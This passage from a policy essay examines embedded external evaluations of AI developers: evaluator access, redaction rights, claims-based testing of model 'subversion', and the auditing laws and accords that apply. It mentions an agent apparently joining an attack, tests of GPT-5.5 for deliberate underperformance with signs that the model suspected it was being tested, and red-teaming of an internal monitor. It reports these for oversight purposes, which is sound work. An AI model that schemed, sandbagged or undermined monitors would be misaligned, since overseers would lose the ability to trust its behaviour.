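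### Anthropic's arrangements and the reports so far

Anthropic hosted the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026, before either pledge. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That is a modest precedent, and Amodei's September commitment goes further because he promised a continuing arrangement. But a pledge doesn't settle who picks the evaluators' staff or who can redact their reports.

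METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

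The November agreements are better on this last point because they let both Apollo and Transluce explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential. Readers can't yet judge how useful the rights are, since Transluce's six weeks of access run until at least mid-January 2027.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of the restrictions. They worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and evaluators on site will come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away and waiting periods before they can join a competitor. These measures protect secrets without giving the developer control over the conclusions. But a developer with the right to remove anything non-public from a report can also remove the evidence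 readers need to judge a finding.

### The right to look and the right to intervene

Employee-like access mostly describes what evaluators may see by reading logs, interviewing staff and inspecting code. Intervening is different because evaluators change something and observe how the system responds.

The Hugging Face investigators had many transcripts but, according to Charnock and colleagues, couldn't query the model involved. They could read what an agent did after receiving a message from another agent, but couldn't rerun the agent without that message to see whether it would still have joined the attack. METR's employee at Anthropic had a limited right to intervene, since testing a monitor by attacking it means choosing its inputs.

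Three of the November agreements let the evaluators change some of the model's inputs. Apollo can send its own queries to checkpoints, Transluce can run some of its own tests, and METR can design experiments that try to draw out misbehaviour. Goodfire's platform can analyse a model's internals, but it is unclear whether Goodfire may change them as part of a test. The reported terms don't give Apollo, METR or Transluce a general right to edit activations, retrain a copy or switch off a safeguard. METR's experiments might include some of these, depending on what access it agrees with OpenAI.

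Evaluators with access to earlier checkpoints can find things that testing the finished model can't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Suppose a model lies in 2% of runs before a stage of training and 12% afterwards. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint knows that something went wrong, but one who can run the same test on both checkpoints also knows which stage to investigate.

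Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the whole later part of training, including the tasks, the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. METR's project at OpenAI covers some of this for one run. But even an evaluator with every record of a run can only guess what the model would have learned from a different reward. Finding out requires training another copy with the reward changed, which may be too expensive for a very large run but possible for a short stage of it.

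Letting evaluators read a model's reasoning can change how people interpret a test. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, which would have been reassuring on its own. But Apollo could also read the reasoning, and 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition.

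Prior approval weakens the right to intervene. A developer that hears about each experiment in advance can refuse the ones likely to embarrass it, or change the system before they begin. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option and recommend continuous ones, which have a similar advantage because the developer can't prepare for a single visit. For some experiments, the evaluator and developer could agree on a long list in advance, and the evaluator could then run a few chosen at random. The developer could still object to an unsafe experiment, but only before knowing which ones the evaluator would run.

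### From access to evidence

Even generous access can produce little evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and learn a great deal without testing anything that might have turned out badly for the company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes starting with the developer's safety claims and trying to verify or falsify each one. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo thinks developers must be able to make. Here, "subversion" means a model's attempt to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors.

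1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about it.

The third claim is the easiest to disprove, because one confirmed attempt is enough, but it is much harder to verify. If Apollo examines 10,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and finds no attempt, the rate is probably below 0.03%, by the 3/n rule. For a company that runs a million sessions a week, that still allows up to 300 attempts a week, even if Apollo recognises every attempt it sees. The "never" in the third claim therefore depends on the fourth claim, that the developer's monitors would have noticed an attempt.

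Starting from claims makes it clear what result would count against the developer. But a developer can avoid scrutiny by making few or vague claims. Apollo partly prevents this by specifying the four claims itself. These claims cover only subversion, so a model that is careless with customers' data, for example, could satisfy all four.

In October 2026, METR proposed a broader approach, with a method for working out the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones reports that METR thinks outside experimenters should ideally be able to use the same code and infrastructure as staff who work on similar problems, including the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than this proposal, which is for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mowshowitz,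 METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

A survey can find faults that nobody has made claims about, but it is harder for evaluators to know when they have looked enough. Surveys and tests of specific claims work best together. For example, a survey of one training run could reveal a kind of misbehaviour, and an evaluator could then turn it into a claim about other runs and test that claim on a random sample.

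The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer did its own assessment from those that use independent methods. Transluce's project is mainly the first kind, and METR's is closer to the second. Someone reviewing the developer's work can find a wrong calculation or a missing control, but may accept the developer's choice of what to measure. An independent test doesn't depend on that choice, though it may be less thorough because the evaluator has less time and knows the system less well.

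Readers also need to know the conditions under which an evaluator worked. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will rely on it to document its conditions in the final report. If other evaluators do the same, their conditions will be easier to compare. Following such a standard can help readers see what might have biased a finding, though it can't show that the finding is correct.

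Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Suppose an evaluator asks for the records of 20 training runs, receives 15 and finds a serious fault in one. A report that mentions only the 15 would give a rate of 6.7%. Readers who know about the five refusals can work out that between one and six of the 20 runs are faulty, or 5% to 30%. They can no longer assume that the missing runs resemble the others, although the refusals don't prove that the company is hiding anything.

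Charnock and colleagues go further. They recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that developers give a reason whenever they refuse a request. Evaluators should also publish detailed reports at least every three months, state whether any redaction affects the conclusions, and keep editorial control so that a developer can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce's pilot does well on disclosure by these standards, but badly on duration and access.

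### What law and voluntary commitments require

An Illinois law, SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the law. That section requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

Under this wording, the auditor checks whether the developer met its obligations, which may not involve testing a model. If a developer's framework relied on its own models to grade their successors, an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed the framework without checking whether the grades were right. Although the audit is compulsory, the developer hires the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, so the auditor depends on the developer for its next contract.

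The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closer to requiring an independent test than the Illinois audit, which concerns compliance. Companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators conduct model evaluations.

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that commitment but fall short of Altman's pledge, in which he promised more.

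An evaluator's findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its questions had caused other delays. The group also sees signs that OpenAI's nonprofit may not be overseeing the company as independently as it should. Because the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.
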